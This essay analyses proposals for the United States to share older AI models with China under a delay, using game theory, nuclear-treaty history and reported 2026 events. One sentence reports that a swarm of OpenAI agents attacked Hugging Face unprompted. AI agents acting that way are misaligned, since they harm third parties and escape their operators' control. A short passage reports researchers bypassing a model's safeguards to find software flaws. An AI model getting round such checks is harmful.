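Sharing avoids the problem because the laggard can always return to the race from the same distance behind, which gives the leader the same reason to share next year as it has now. In Stafford and Trager's results, sharing works and payment fails when ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is probably far off. Quick discoveries let the laggard predict fairly well when the payments would stop, but they don't change the gap when the leader shares.

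The same reasoning applies to how the leader delivers its models. Stafford and Trager mention access through an interface as another way to compensate a laggard, but do not model it. Such access seems closer to payment than to sharing, because the recipient can use the model but learns little about how to build the next one. The recipient's threat to resume racing therefore weakens each year.

Handing over the weights is somewhere in between, because they do not include the training data or the methods used to produce them. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) criticises Stafford and Trager's model for treating knowledge as an amount that one side can simply pass to another, when it consists of evidence and a framework for drawing conclusions from it. If the recipient learns too little from the shared models about how to make better ones, the gap in research ability grows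 even while the gap in delivered models stays fixed. The deal could then break down in the same way as one based on payments.

### What the model leaves out

A laggard that stops all research under the deal may lose its means of enforcing it. In the model, a laggard that has done no research for years can restart at full speed, but a real one would have lost staff and experience unless it had kept some research going as insurance. In the example, a laggard that took 2.5 periods to restart would fall about one more unit behind in that time. At a gap of 2, it would then be no more of a threat than a laggard that started 3 behind, and the leader would stop sharing.

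The model also leaves out theft, so the laggard can gain knowledge only by research or as a gift. If a laggard at a gap of 2 stole one unit of knowledge, it would be at a gap of 1, where it prefers to race. It would also avoid most of the cost of research and the failures that can expose a secret programme. The possibility of theft would make a leader more cautious about a deal that seems safe in the model.

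The model also assumes that the laggard cares only about benefits and losses, so coming second does not hurt its pride. In the example, even humiliation equivalent to a loss of 0.2 a period, a fifth of what the laggard would spend on research, would make it refuse the deal at a gap of 2. It would still accept at a gap of 3, but the leader refuses there, so no deal would be possible at any gap.

For the laggard, the deal's most important omission is any protection once the race ends. The laggard receives ordinary advances while it waits, then suffers the same loss as if it had raced and lost. Under lagged sharing, the leader would also promise to share the decisive AI model after the delay. In the example, if the leader could bind itself to reduce the loss from 4 to 3.5 a period for a laggard that had kept the deal, the laggard would accept even at a gap of 1. The leader would still do better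 by keeping the deal, provided the concession lowered its payoff by less than about 0.38 a period. But nothing in the game-theoretic model could hold the leader to such a promise, because the laggard's only threat is to race, and by then the race would be over.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty as a precedent

Stafford and Trager's historical case is the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and received a promise of access to civil nuclear technology. The "IAEA" in the paper's title is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear energy and inspects them to check that they are not making bombs. In the comparison with AI, civil nuclear technology stands for ordinary advances and the bomb for transformative AI.

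The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on the core of the Non-Proliferation Treaty by the end of 1966, and their draft covered only the spread of nuclear weapons. Many other states objected to a permanent division between countries that had nuclear weapons and countries that did not. Goldschmidt, in *The Negotiation of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)*, describes how their demands differed. The least developed countries wanted progress on disarmament, a promise that nuclear powers would not threaten them, and real help with civil nuclear energy. India and Brazil complained of discrimination and wanted the nuclear powers to stop making new weapons. West Germany, Japan and Italy feared falling behind in the civil nuclear industry, and West Germany and Japan also warned that inspections could be a cover for industrial espionage.

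India's position had hardened after China's first nuclear test in 1964. *NPT@50*, an account from the Indian research institute IDSA, says India also wanted protection for states without nuclear weapons and safeguards that would not obstruct their civil programmes. *Into the bargain*, a history of the negotiations, concludes that the superpowers had to agree with each other but also needed wide support for the treaty to be legitimate. This gave states without nuclear weapons the chance to write some of their own preferences into it.

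The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA), contains the resulting concessions. Article III requires states without nuclear weapons to accept inspections, but these must not hamper their economic or technological development. Article IV confirms their right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits all parties to "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information" for that purpose. Article VI commits the parties only to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. Article X lets a state withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. This preserves something like the threat in Stafford and Trager's model, because a state that no longer benefits can leave and start a weapons programme.

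Goldschmidt recalls that when the have-nots met at a conference in August 1968, after the treaty had opened for signature, they were still bitter and resentful about the pressure the great powers had put on them. A bargain can evidently win signatures even when the weaker side doesn't feel that it is fair.

### Was it really a bargain?

The historian Dane Swango denies that the NPT was an exchange of civil technology for restraint. *H-Diplo/ISSF Forum, No. 8* (Gavin, Gheorghe and colleagues, 2015), a set of reviews of new work on the treaty, gives his reasons. The United States gave up little by accepting Article IV's promise of civil nuclear technology, because it already helped other countries with civil nuclear energy and continued to do so. It was also willing to help countries that stayed outside the treaty, so joining did not earn them much. And the promise appealed most to countries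 with little nuclear technology, which were not the ones the United States was worried about.

Jane Vaynman, one of the reviewers, reads Swango as showing that the promise mattered for reaching the treaty, even though few people expected the nuclear powers to keep it. Stafford and Trager similarly reply that, whatever the Americans intended, the promise was essential to persuading the states without nuclear weapons. That seems right about the 1968 negotiation. But their model also requires that the flow of technology kept states from building bombs afterwards, and this does not show that it did.

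Suppliers later tied aid more closely to restraint. Gibbons (2020), in *Supply to Deny*, finds that after India tested a nuclear device in 1974, most major suppliers made their help conditional on joining non-proliferation agreements, which helped persuade some states to join. Swango's objection would apply in much the same way to offering China year-old AI models, since it already has better ones.

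### How well the precedent fits the model

Stafford and Trager see the Goldilocks effect in the negotiations. They think the nuclear powers made concessions because several states were close to having a bomb, and most of the states without one accepted because they were not too close. The list of countries that stayed out gives this some support. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported in *Evaluation of U.S. Efforts to Promote Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* that 114 countries had joined by July 1980. The countries that had neither signed nor ratified included India, Pakistan, Israel, South Africa, Brazil, Argentina and Spain, all of which GAO counted as advanced or rapidly advancing in nuclear technology.

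But West Germany, Japan and Italy were also advanced, and they accepted the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They had American protection, while India, Pakistan and Israel, which stayed out, had hostile neighbours and no comparable guarantee. Security seems to explain this difference better than the size of the technological gap. Stafford and Trager note that a minor power under a major power's nuclear umbrella will accept risks in giving up a technology that a major power would not accept. China has no such protector, and the offer of older models would come from the state it fears.

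In the model, the laggard gets technology from the leader, but the industrial countries wanted the freedom to develop their own. Goldschmidt says that West Germany, Japan and Italy would give up the bomb only if they had complete freedom in civil nuclear work, and that they read the treaty as banning explosions and permitting everything else. The most capable countries without the bomb continued their own research instead of waiting for the nuclear powers to supply them. On the day the treaty came into force in 1970, West Germany signed an agreement with Britain and the Netherlands to enrich uranium.

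Stafford and Trager say a real agreement could let the laggard do related research as long as it stayed far enough from the forbidden technology. That limit would be harder to set for AI than for nuclear weapons, where negotiators could at least name what was forbidden. The same AI model may write software, speed up research and find weaknesses in a rival's networks, and nobody knows which further advance would be transformative. China might well demand the freedom that West Germany obtained, and the United States would find it hard to say where that freedom should end.

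Another difference is that the nuclear powers already had the bomb when they made the treaty. Stafford and Trager treat this as a simpler version of their model, in which the leader reaches its goal at once. But in the model the game then ends, and the laggard has nothing left to bargain with. In 1968, states without the bomb could bargain because they could still build their own, even though five states had already done so. The treaty is thus better evidence about a technology in which latecomers can catch up than about one in which the first state to succeed wins permanently.

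The treaty's effect is also uncertain. The National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008) records that American intelligence had warned of as many as 15 countries with reasons to build nuclear weapons, and that only five more states did so after the treaty. It leaves open how much of this was due to the treaty. Gavin and colleagues point out that the superpowers also used alliances and the threat of sanctions. In June 2025 Israel and the United States used military force to stop Iran from crossing the nuclear threshold, according to a report from Harvard's Belfer Center. In the model, by contrast, the leader's only response to a breach is to stop sharing and start racing.

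Above all, the treaty did not limit the main rivals' own arsenals. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep nuclear weapons from other states, including many of their allies, but kept building their own. China and France, which already had the bomb, were still outside the treaty in 1980. A closer parallel to the offer of older AI models would have been the United States offering Moscow reactors in the 1940s in return for a promise not to build a bomb.

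## Fear of permanent subordination and doubt that the leader will keep sharing

The leader keeps sharing because the rival threatens to race, but a rival that stops its own research gradually loses the ability to carry out that threat. The rival can foresee this before it signs, so it may refuse an offer that would leave both sides better off.

### The commitment problem

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why states fight when war is destructive and both would be better off with some settlement. One answer is the commitment problem, in which one side will later have reason to break a deal and no outside authority can enforce it. A rising state would gladly promise moderation to avoid a war now, but both sides know it can demand more once it is stronger. The declining state may therefore attack while it still has a good chance of winning.

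This can happen even when neither state misreads the other. In Fearon's account, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an attack. German leaders in 1914 feared the growth of Russian power. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint in the Balkans, but Fearon thinks such a promise was so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. He doubts that Germany's fear of Russian growth caused the war by itself.

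A second example from Fearon is closer to lagged sharing, because it concerns giving up a source of strength. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland. The Finns refused, largely because they believed Stalin would use the islands to press them for more, and the two countries went to war. A recipient's frontier programme is like those islands, because the leader wants the recipient to give it up and the recipient would use it to resist the next demand.

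*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) shows that a bargain fails when the shift in power from one period to the next is greater than the bargaining surplus, which is what the two sides together save by not fighting. The same reasoning can apply to an AI race if racing stands in for fighting. Let d be the share of everything at stake that a race would waste, and let Δ be the fall in the recipient's chance of winning if it pauses its own work. If both states care about the future nearly as much as the present, the recipient races when Δ(1 − d) is greater than d.

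Suppose a race wastes a fifth of what is at stake. The recipient then races if stopping would lower its chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points. With a 45 per cent chance today, it can expect 0.36 of the total by racing now. If stopping would lower its chance to 25 per cent, the leader could later expect 0.60 by racing and would accept no less. That leaves up to 0.40 for the recipient, which does better to stop. If its chance would fall to 15 per cent, at most 0.32 is left, and the recipient does better to race at once. A recipient that starts with a 20 per cent chance cannot lose 25 points, so on these numbers it would keep to the deal.

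One solution Fearon mentions is for a rising state to give its rival some of the sources of its new strength, so that the rival no longer declines. European powers did something like this when a state that gained territory let its neighbours make compensating gains. Lagged sharing could compensate a rival in this way, but only if what the leader shares preserves the rival's ability to compete, which model weights alone may not do.

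*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to the period before one state develops superintelligence, and concludes that the commitment problem adds to a significant risk of pre-emptive war.

### Stopped deliveries, worse models and a widening gap

The most obvious fear is that the leader will stop deliveries. A leader that intends to break its promise has the most reason to do so when it has a model that might decide the contest. Under a twelve-month delay, the recipient would not notice for up to a year, because the models due in the meantime would still arrive on time. A longer delay makes each delivery less valuable and also gives the leader more time to pull away before the recipient sees any breach. In Stafford and Trager's model, the leader never shares the last discovery.

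A leader could also keep delivering models but send worse ones than it promised, or leave out its best. Anthropic already releases one underlying model in two forms for safety reasons. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes releasing Claude Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer, only to a small number of partners for cyber defence. Some of the safeguards are separate programs that screen requests, and a recipient that held the weights could leave those out. Others come from training the model to decline dangerous requests. The leader could use similar training to weaken any ability it did not want a rival to have.

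The recipient can test what it receives, but it needs something to compare the results with. If the leader had released the model publicly, the recipient could use the scores that outside testers published at the time. If a year-old model scored much lower, the recipient would know that something was missing. No such scores would exist for a model the leader had kept to itself.

Even a leader that kept its word could leave the recipient further and further behind. If some measure of AI capability doubles every twelve months, a twelve-month lag means that the leader's models are always twice as capable as the recipient's. If progress speeds up and capability doubles every six months, the same lag means a factor of four, and if it doubles every three months, a factor of sixteen. A treaty could tie the delay to the leader's rate of progress, but the recipient would have to measure that rate,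 including progress on models nobody outside has seen.

### How reliable the promise has to be

In the earlier example, the recipient has a 20 per cent chance of winning 100 and racing costs 10. Racing is therefore worth 10 on average, while stopping under conditional sharing is worth 40. Let r be the probability that the leader keeps its promise. If the leader breaks it, the recipient ends up with −50, which is worse than racing and losing, because it has neither the deliveries nor a programme of its own. The recipient accepts only if 40r − 50(1 − r) is greater than 10, so r must be above two thirds.

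This result depends heavily on the loss after a cut-off and the value of the deliveries. The table shows how high r must be for other values. The right-hand column is for a recipient that values the deliveries at 25 because it expects weakened models or a widening gap.

| Recipient's loss if the leader cuts it off | Deliveries worth 40 | Deliveries worth 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 40% |
| 50 | 67% | 80% |
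| 100 | 79% | 88% |
| 500 | 94% | 97% |

If the loss would be permanent, the recipient moves to a lower row of the table, where the promise must be more reliable. Suppose the recipient loses 5 a year if it is cut off, and values each year at 95 per cent of the year before. If it can rebuild its programme within three years, the total loss is about 14, and a promise with a 45 per cent chance of being kept is good enough. If it can never recover, the loss is 100, and the promise must be 79 per cent reliable. For a government that thinks the winner of the AI race will control the loser for good, the loss could be many times larger, and the promise would have to be almost certain to be kept.

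The leader also has to keep its promise repeatedly, and ten annual deliveries would span at least two American presidencies. If the recipient needs all ten and the leader is equally likely to make each one, a two-thirds chance of receiving them all requires a 96 per cent chance each year. A 94 per cent chance of receiving them all requires more than 99 per cent each year.

However, a state that races can also end up permanently subordinate. The example gives the loser of a race 0, but a government that dreads subordination should give that outcome a negative value. If losing the race is worth −50, the same as being cut off, then racing is worth −30 on average, and the recipient should accept a promise with only a 22 per cent chance of being kept. So fear of subordination raises the threshold only when stopping makes subordination more likely, or more complete, than racing would. For a recipient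 with an even chance of winning, racing is still worth 15 and the threshold is 72 per cent. A fearful government therefore has some reason to take the deal if it thinks it will probably lose the race, but good reason to insist on guarantees if it thinks it might win.

The calculation also treats r as fixed, but the commitment problem suggests that it falls over time. Without any sharing, the recipient in the example races only if its chance of winning is above 10 per cent. If a few years out of the race cut that chance from 20 per cent to below 10, it will stay out whether or not the leader shares. The leader then gains nothing by sharing, except perhaps a better reputation with other states.

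### The Soviet promise of a bomb to China

The Soviet Union once broke a promise to share technology with China. The two countries signed a secret agreement on new defence technology on October 15, 1957. In August 1963, the Chinese government said publicly that Moscow had promised to supply a sample atomic bomb and the technical data for making one. Soviet specialists helped China with missiles, a research reactor and a uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou.

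The Soviet Union never delivered the bomb. On June 20, 1959, its party leadership wrote to Beijing that it was holding back the sample and the data. The letter cited the Geneva talks with the United States and Britain on banning nuclear tests, and proposed returning to the question in about two years. By then the Soviet and Chinese governments had also quarrelled over Taiwan and over how much risk of nuclear war to run. In the summer of 1960 the Soviet Union withdrew all its specialists. China continued alone, code-named the project 596 after the year and month of the Soviet letter, and tested its first bomb on October 16, 1964.

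The Soviet Union was China's ally, but it broke a written promise to China within two years, without having handed over the most valuable item. China had not broken any condition comparable to a ban on racing. Moscow's interests had changed, partly because it wanted an agreement with a third country. A recipient of AI models would face the same danger, since a new president, a crisis over Taiwan or pressure from an ally could end the deliveries even if the recipient behaved well.

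The episode is weaker evidence for the commitment problem in Fearon's sense. China's being too weak to resist was not why the Soviet Union stopped helping. If anything, the Soviet Union was uneasy about how strong China would become. China had also decided in January 1955, before the agreement, to build a bomb, and it never gave up its own work in return for the promise, so it lost only time and money. A state that had stopped its programme in 1957 would have been much worse off in 1960, which is the outcome the −50 in the example represents. Chinese officials considering an American offer would surely know this history.

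### Reagan's offer to share missile defence

The Soviet Union later received such an offer itself. In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme for a shield against ballistic missiles. Soviet leaders feared that the shield would let the United States strike first without worrying about retaliation, and Reagan responded by offering to share it. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986 he repeated the offer to Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, and tied it to the abolition of both sides' offensive ballistic missiles.

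According to the American record of the meeting, Gorbachev replied that he could not take the idea seriously. He pointed out that the United States would not even share oil equipment, machine tools or dairy machinery. He wanted the United States to confine the programme to the laboratory for ten years instead. Reagan refused, and the summit ended without an agreement.

Gorbachev sensibly judged Reagan's promise to share the SDI missile shield by how the United States behaved over smaller promises. Reagan may well have meant what he said, but the shield would have taken many years to build, and a later president would have had to hand it over. The United States never built it, and the Clinton administration ended SDI in 1993. A Chinese government could apply the same test today and ask why a country that restricts chip sales, and has reversed itself on the H200, would reliably hand over the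 models that run on those chips.

Reagan was offering something that did not exist, so Gorbachev had nothing to inspect and no earlier deliveries to judge by. Lagged sharing would be easier to believe in this respect, because the leader could hand over the first model on the day of signing. Although Gorbachev did not believe Reagan's offer, the two countries still signed a treaty in December 1987 to destroy their intermediate-range missiles, and it allowed each side to inspect the other's compliance.

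### American controls on access in 2026

The United States recently showed how quickly it can cut off access to a model. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that on June 12 the company received an order to bar all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. The order gave no details of the security concern behind it. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at such short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

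The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify software flaws. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws, and it trained a new filter to block the technique. The government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days.

The order's legal basis was new. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department treated remote use of a model as an export. It had taken the opposite view of cloud software in three earlier advisory opinions, and Congress was still considering a bill to let it control remote use. The department relied partly on rules about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but applied the restriction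 to foreigners from every country. A foreign government could not have predicted this by reading American law. One of Anthropic's customers has challenged the order in court, but that remedy would be of little use to a rival state.

Controls on the most capable models have continued in other forms. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited two people who said the government would decide which organisations could use new frontier models. A White House official denied this and said the companies decide. At the end of November, Anthropic made Mythos 5.2 available to verified security teams in the American public sector, according to its *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders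 can now find and fix hidden vulnerabilities* (2026).

MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, says the June order revealed a "kill switch" for American models and expects this to make other countries unwilling to depend on them. China is already wary of American models. American AI companies do not officially serve Chinese users, though many get access through foreign intermediaries, and the Chinese authorities recently told users to remove Anthropic's models. MacCarthy adds that China is moving towards similar controls on its own best models, so a Chinese promise to share would face the same doubts.

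The June order showed that one department can stop access within hours, without giving its reasons, even for the citizens of allies. A foreign customer with a copy of the weights could have kept using the model throughout. The interruption was short, however, and the order should not be counted as a broken promise, because the United States had not promised any foreign government access.

Chinese officials seem to be watching American policy closely. Mark Beall, a former director of AI strategy at the Pentagon, met Communist Party advisers, laboratory directors and security strategists in China in spring 2026. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, he reports that they each complained about export controls, limits on remote use of computing power and the blacklisting of companies, in that order. When Beall remarked that the United States and the Soviet Union had needed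 more than a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis to build nuclear coordination, one of them replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

That is a single remark by an unnamed person, and it was about arms control rather than shared technology. Still, it suggests a worry that a state can cooperate with the United States, see the agreements kept, and decline as a power anyway. Better guarantees from the leader would not remove that worry. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will not agree to any deal on the pace of AI that keeps it permanently in second place.

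### Whether deliveries can build trust

Supporters of lagged sharing have two good replies. The first is that each on-time delivery gives the recipient more reason to expect the next. Fearon accepts that states can build reputations if they deal with each other often enough in similar situations. Suppose the recipient initially thinks the leader is equally likely to be reliable or an opportunist, and that an opportunist has an 80 per cent chance of making each delivery. After five deliveries, the recipient should think the leader is 75 per cent likely to be reliable, which is above the two-thirds threshold.

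But a clever opportunist would make every delivery until it had a model worth keeping to itself. The recipient would then learn nothing from the five deliveries and should still put the odds at even. Fearon makes a related point with two gunslingers who would each like to shoot the other in the back. Repetition cannot make them trust each other, however long they expect to live side by side, because the one who is cheated may not be alive to retaliate. If a lead in AI can become decisive, the recipient is in much the same position. If it cannot, the recipient can survive and punish a breach, and can rely much more on a record of deliveries.

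The other reply is that a recipient loses less from being cut off because it keeps the weights it already has. If this reduces the loss in the example from 50 to 20, the promise needs to be only 50 per cent reliable instead of 67. But the benefit fades. If capability doubles every year, a recipient that received year-old models and did no work of its own would be a factor of two behind when the deliveries stopped and a factor of sixteen behind three years later. The old weights would help it most if it used them immediately to restart its own research.

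The recipient could also protect itself by giving up its programme gradually, one part for each delivery. Fearon's later work on bargaining over territory, which Powell describes, gives this some support. In the model, the two states never fight as long as each concession changes the balance of power only slightly. In Powell's version, war becomes certain only if a single concession shifts the odds of winning by at least d/(1 − d), where d is the share of the stakes that fighting destroys. If fighting destroys a fifth, the threshold is 25 percentage points. Closing every laboratory at once might cause a shift of that size, but cancelling a single training run probably would not.

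But this kind of peace is hard on the weaker state. At each step in the model, the stronger state demands as much as it can without making its rival prefer to fight. A state that accepted a guaranteed second place could therefore concede step by step until it was permanently subordinate, though racing would not have been better at any point.

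## Status and the refusal of a fixed second place

A recipient could trust the leader to deliver every model on time, expect to be richer and safer as a result, and still refuse the offer. It might refuse because of status, which is a state's rank as others recognise it. A government may find it humiliating to sign an agreement that puts it second, whatever it gets in return. It might also refuse because of what scholars of international relations call a concern for relative gains, where a state turns down a profitable deal because the other side would profit more and could later use the difference against it.

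These objections call for different changes to the offer. A shorter delay reduces the leader's advantage, which should reassure a recipient that worries about relative gains. But a recipient that objects to the status of second place would still be second, even if it were only one month behind.

### When the other side gains more

In *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation*, Grieco (1988) expressed the concern as a formula. If a state gains V from an agreement and its partner gains W, the agreement is worth V − k(W − V) to that state, where k measures how much the state minds the gap between their gains. Grieco expected k to be larger between adversaries than between allies.

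Suppose that lagged sharing with a six-month delay would be worth 20 to the recipient and 60 to the leader, which no longer has to race. The recipient subtracts k times the gap of 40 from its own gain, so it values the deal at 20 − 40k and refuses if k is above 0.5. If a two-month delay changes the gains to 35 and 45, it refuses only if k is above 3.5. The leader makes the same calculation. When both have a k of 1, each must gain at least half as much as the other, and when both have a k of 4, at least four fifths as much. So even two suspicious states could agree on some delay if it divided the gains almost equally.

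Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that concern about relative gains blocks cooperation mainly when there are only two states and they care about little else. With more states, falling behind one partner matters less because both partners can gain on everyone else. AI is close to the two-state case, since the leading laboratories are American and their nearest competitors are Chinese.

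Powell argued in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991) that states need not care about the gap for its own sake, but do care when losses from fighting would be low enough for the side with the larger gain to benefit from attacking. On this view, a recipient with a secure nuclear deterrent could accept a lag of six months, unless it expected the leader's next model to locate its missile submarines. The objection is then much the same as the fear of a decisive advantage, and a delay too short for the leader to exploit would answer it.

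### When the rank itself is the objection

In *Status Seekers*, Larson and Shevchenko (2010) studied how China and Russia responded to American dominance. They write that a state seeking higher standing can adopt the leading states' values and try to join their club, compete with them in the field where they excel, or look for another field in which to lead. They expect a state to compete when the club seems closed to it and the ranking seems unfair or likely to change.

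A fixed lag comes close to meeting both conditions. The agreement would bar the recipient from first place when China trails by only a few months and could plausibly expect to catch up. If Larson and Shevchenko are right, the same offer would offend a state less if it were years behind, because it would be giving up a rank it had little hope of reaching.

In *Fighting for Status*, Renshon (2017) found that states were more likely to start conflicts when they had less recognition than their military strength seemed to warrant, with recognition measured partly by which countries sent them diplomats. In an earlier experiment with political and military leaders, Renshon found that fear of losing status made people put more money into a failing investment. Neither result is about technology races, but they suggest that a state would find a fixed rank harder to accept as it grew stronger, and that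 a government worried about its standing might keep racing after it no longer made sense to do so.

The size of the effect depends on whether agreeing to come second is more humiliating than losing a race. In the earlier example of conditional sharing, racing was worth 10 to the recipient and stopping was worth 40. If the recipient loses H in status by signing the agreement and none by losing a race, it accepts if H is below 30. If losing a race is just as humiliating, it accepts if H is below 150, because it has only one chance in five of winning and would probably suffer the same loss of status by racing. The offer is therefore damaged most by the belief that losing a race is honourable but conceding one is shameful. A recipient with an even chance of winning values racing and stopping equally, at 40, so any loss of status from signing tips it into racing.

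### Beijing's reaction to a proposed slowdown

Nobody has offered China a guaranteed second place in AI. The nearest test came in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed slowing AI development while keeping the United States ahead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI had begun to accelerate its own development. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without anyone asking them to. He thought an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

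Amodei's plan would begin by placing independent evaluators inside AI companies. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and their governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He said this would not require giving up the American lead. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that his essay also included requests for Washington to stop selling China powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and to act against smuggling and the remote use of data centres abroad. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reports that Amodei warned that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world, but also said that a global slowdown would need China's cooperation.

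The reaction was mostly hostile. The commerce ministry in Beijing saw the essay as more evidence that the United States wants "technological hegemony" in AI, according to Stan, citing the state-run newspaper Global Times. The newspaper also interviewed three researchers. Xiang Ligang, who comments on technology policy, said Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan of the Shenzhen Institute said that once people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure".

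A Global Times editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook" meant to curb China's AI, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). A few days before the essay appeared, *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reported that a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster was warning that safety talks could become another way to contain China. Castillo and Chan reported a milder response from the foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, who criticised fearmongering and vicious competition but said that all sides should work together on AI.

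Xiang's objection is about relative gains. Amodei's plan would slow both countries, but the chip restrictions would slow China more. The ministry's complaint about hegemony could be about status as well as power. None of these critics was responding to an offer of models or other compensation for slowing down. Their hostility is therefore fairly good evidence against combining a slowdown with tighter chip controls, but much weaker evidence against lagged sharing.

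Public statements like these are also bargaining positions. The commerce ministry's remarks appeared ten days before a planned summit, and a government that might accept second place has good reason to deny it until it knows what it would be offered in return. Japan did this at the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, where it publicly insisted on a battle fleet 70 per cent as large as the American one. American codebreakers had read the Japanese delegation's telegrams and knew that it would settle for 60 per cent, which it did. American statements need the same caution. The day after Amodei's essay appeared, President Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins", partly to defend his own refusal to slow American companies down. That remark is unlikely to persuade China that second place is worth having.

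### Throttling and a mutual deal

The chief executives of OpenAI and xAI joined Amodei's call for a slowdown. Goldstein and Salib responded in October with a proposal to include China. They expect China to reject any limit on the speed of AI development that would keep it permanently in second place, so they want the United States to be ready to threaten throttling, meaning deliberate pressure on China, to encourage a mutual deal.

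The threat works by making refusal less attractive. Suppose that throttling would halve the recipient's chance of winning in the example, from 20 per cent to 10. Racing would then be worth nothing instead of 10, and the recipient would accept a status cost of up to 40 instead of 30. But giving in to an open threat is also humiliating, and if this raised the status cost by more than 10, the threat would make refusal more likely.

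A deal that bound both countries equally would reduce this problem, because a Chinese government could defend it more easily. The United States could also soften the threat by offering to relax its existing restrictions on chip sales to China in return for a slowdown. That would give China something to show for its restraint, although more chips would also help it catch up if the deal broke down.

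None of the AI measures that Presidents Trump and Xi announced at their September and November meetings limits the pace of development or addresses which country should lead. The three-day September summit in Washington produced the dialogue on AI and the channel for reporting incidents, but no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The two presidents also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). In Shenzhen on November 19 they added the agreement on human involvement in military decisions. At the same gathering, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China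 Safety Coordination* (2026).

They do, however, place the same duties on both countries, which avoids the question of rank. The two governments also seem to understand the value of gestures. Xi returned the welcome Trump had given him in September by meeting him at the airport, which Xi had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Such recognition requires almost no concessions, but it did not settle the dispute over AI chips, which suggests that more than pride divides the two sides.

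### A state that accepted a lower rank

States do sometimes accept a lower rank in exchange for security or wealth. The naval treaty that Japan signed in February 1922 publicly placed its battle fleet third, in a ratio of 5 to 5 to 3 with the fleets of the United States and Britain. Japan accepted partly because its navy was taking up about a third of the national budget, and partly because the Americans and British agreed not to build new fortifications in much of the western Pacific. Those limits made Japan safer near home than the ratio alone suggested.

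The ratio was unpopular with much of the Japanese navy from the beginning. In 1934 Japan demanded a common upper limit that would let all three countries build equally large fleets. The others refused, and at the end of that year Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty. The limits expired at the end of 1936. Japan had by then conquered Manchuria and was planning further expansion, so wounded pride cannot explain the whole decision. The case still suggests that a weaker state can accept a fixed lower rank for more than a decade while the bargain serves its interests, and that anyone who later wants to end the bargain can draw on resentment of the ratio.

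West Germany and Japan later grew rich without nuclear weapons, but they are a poor guide to China because they had American protection and China does not. The same caveat applies to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### Where China looks for status

How much China would mind coming second in frontier models depends on how much it values that ranking. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, criticises Amodei for leaving unclear which capabilities a country must be ahead in, by how much and for how long, to lead in AI. A country could trail in the most capable models but lead in robots, manufacturing or the number of people who use its AI.

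China's official plans show an interest in both rank and widespread use. The government's 2017 national AI plan aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is mostly about use, with a target of more than 70 per cent adoption of AI agents and intelligent devices by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. A government that cared mainly about the second plan might welcome reliable older models, because a hospital or factory seldom needs the newest one. But Chinese developers already provide models good enough for most such uses.

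China also gains status by giving models away. In June 2026 its foreign minister, Wang Yi, invited all countries to join a new organisation for AI cooperation, while the G7, a group of rich democracies, was discussing access to American models for "trusted partners" (Stan 2026, *China pitches free AI for the developing world*). The following month Xi promised to help other countries develop AI, promote Chinese open-source models abroad and train thousands of specialists in developing countries. The journalist Tan (2026) reported in *China wants the world to use its AI* that nearly 30 countries joined the organisation.

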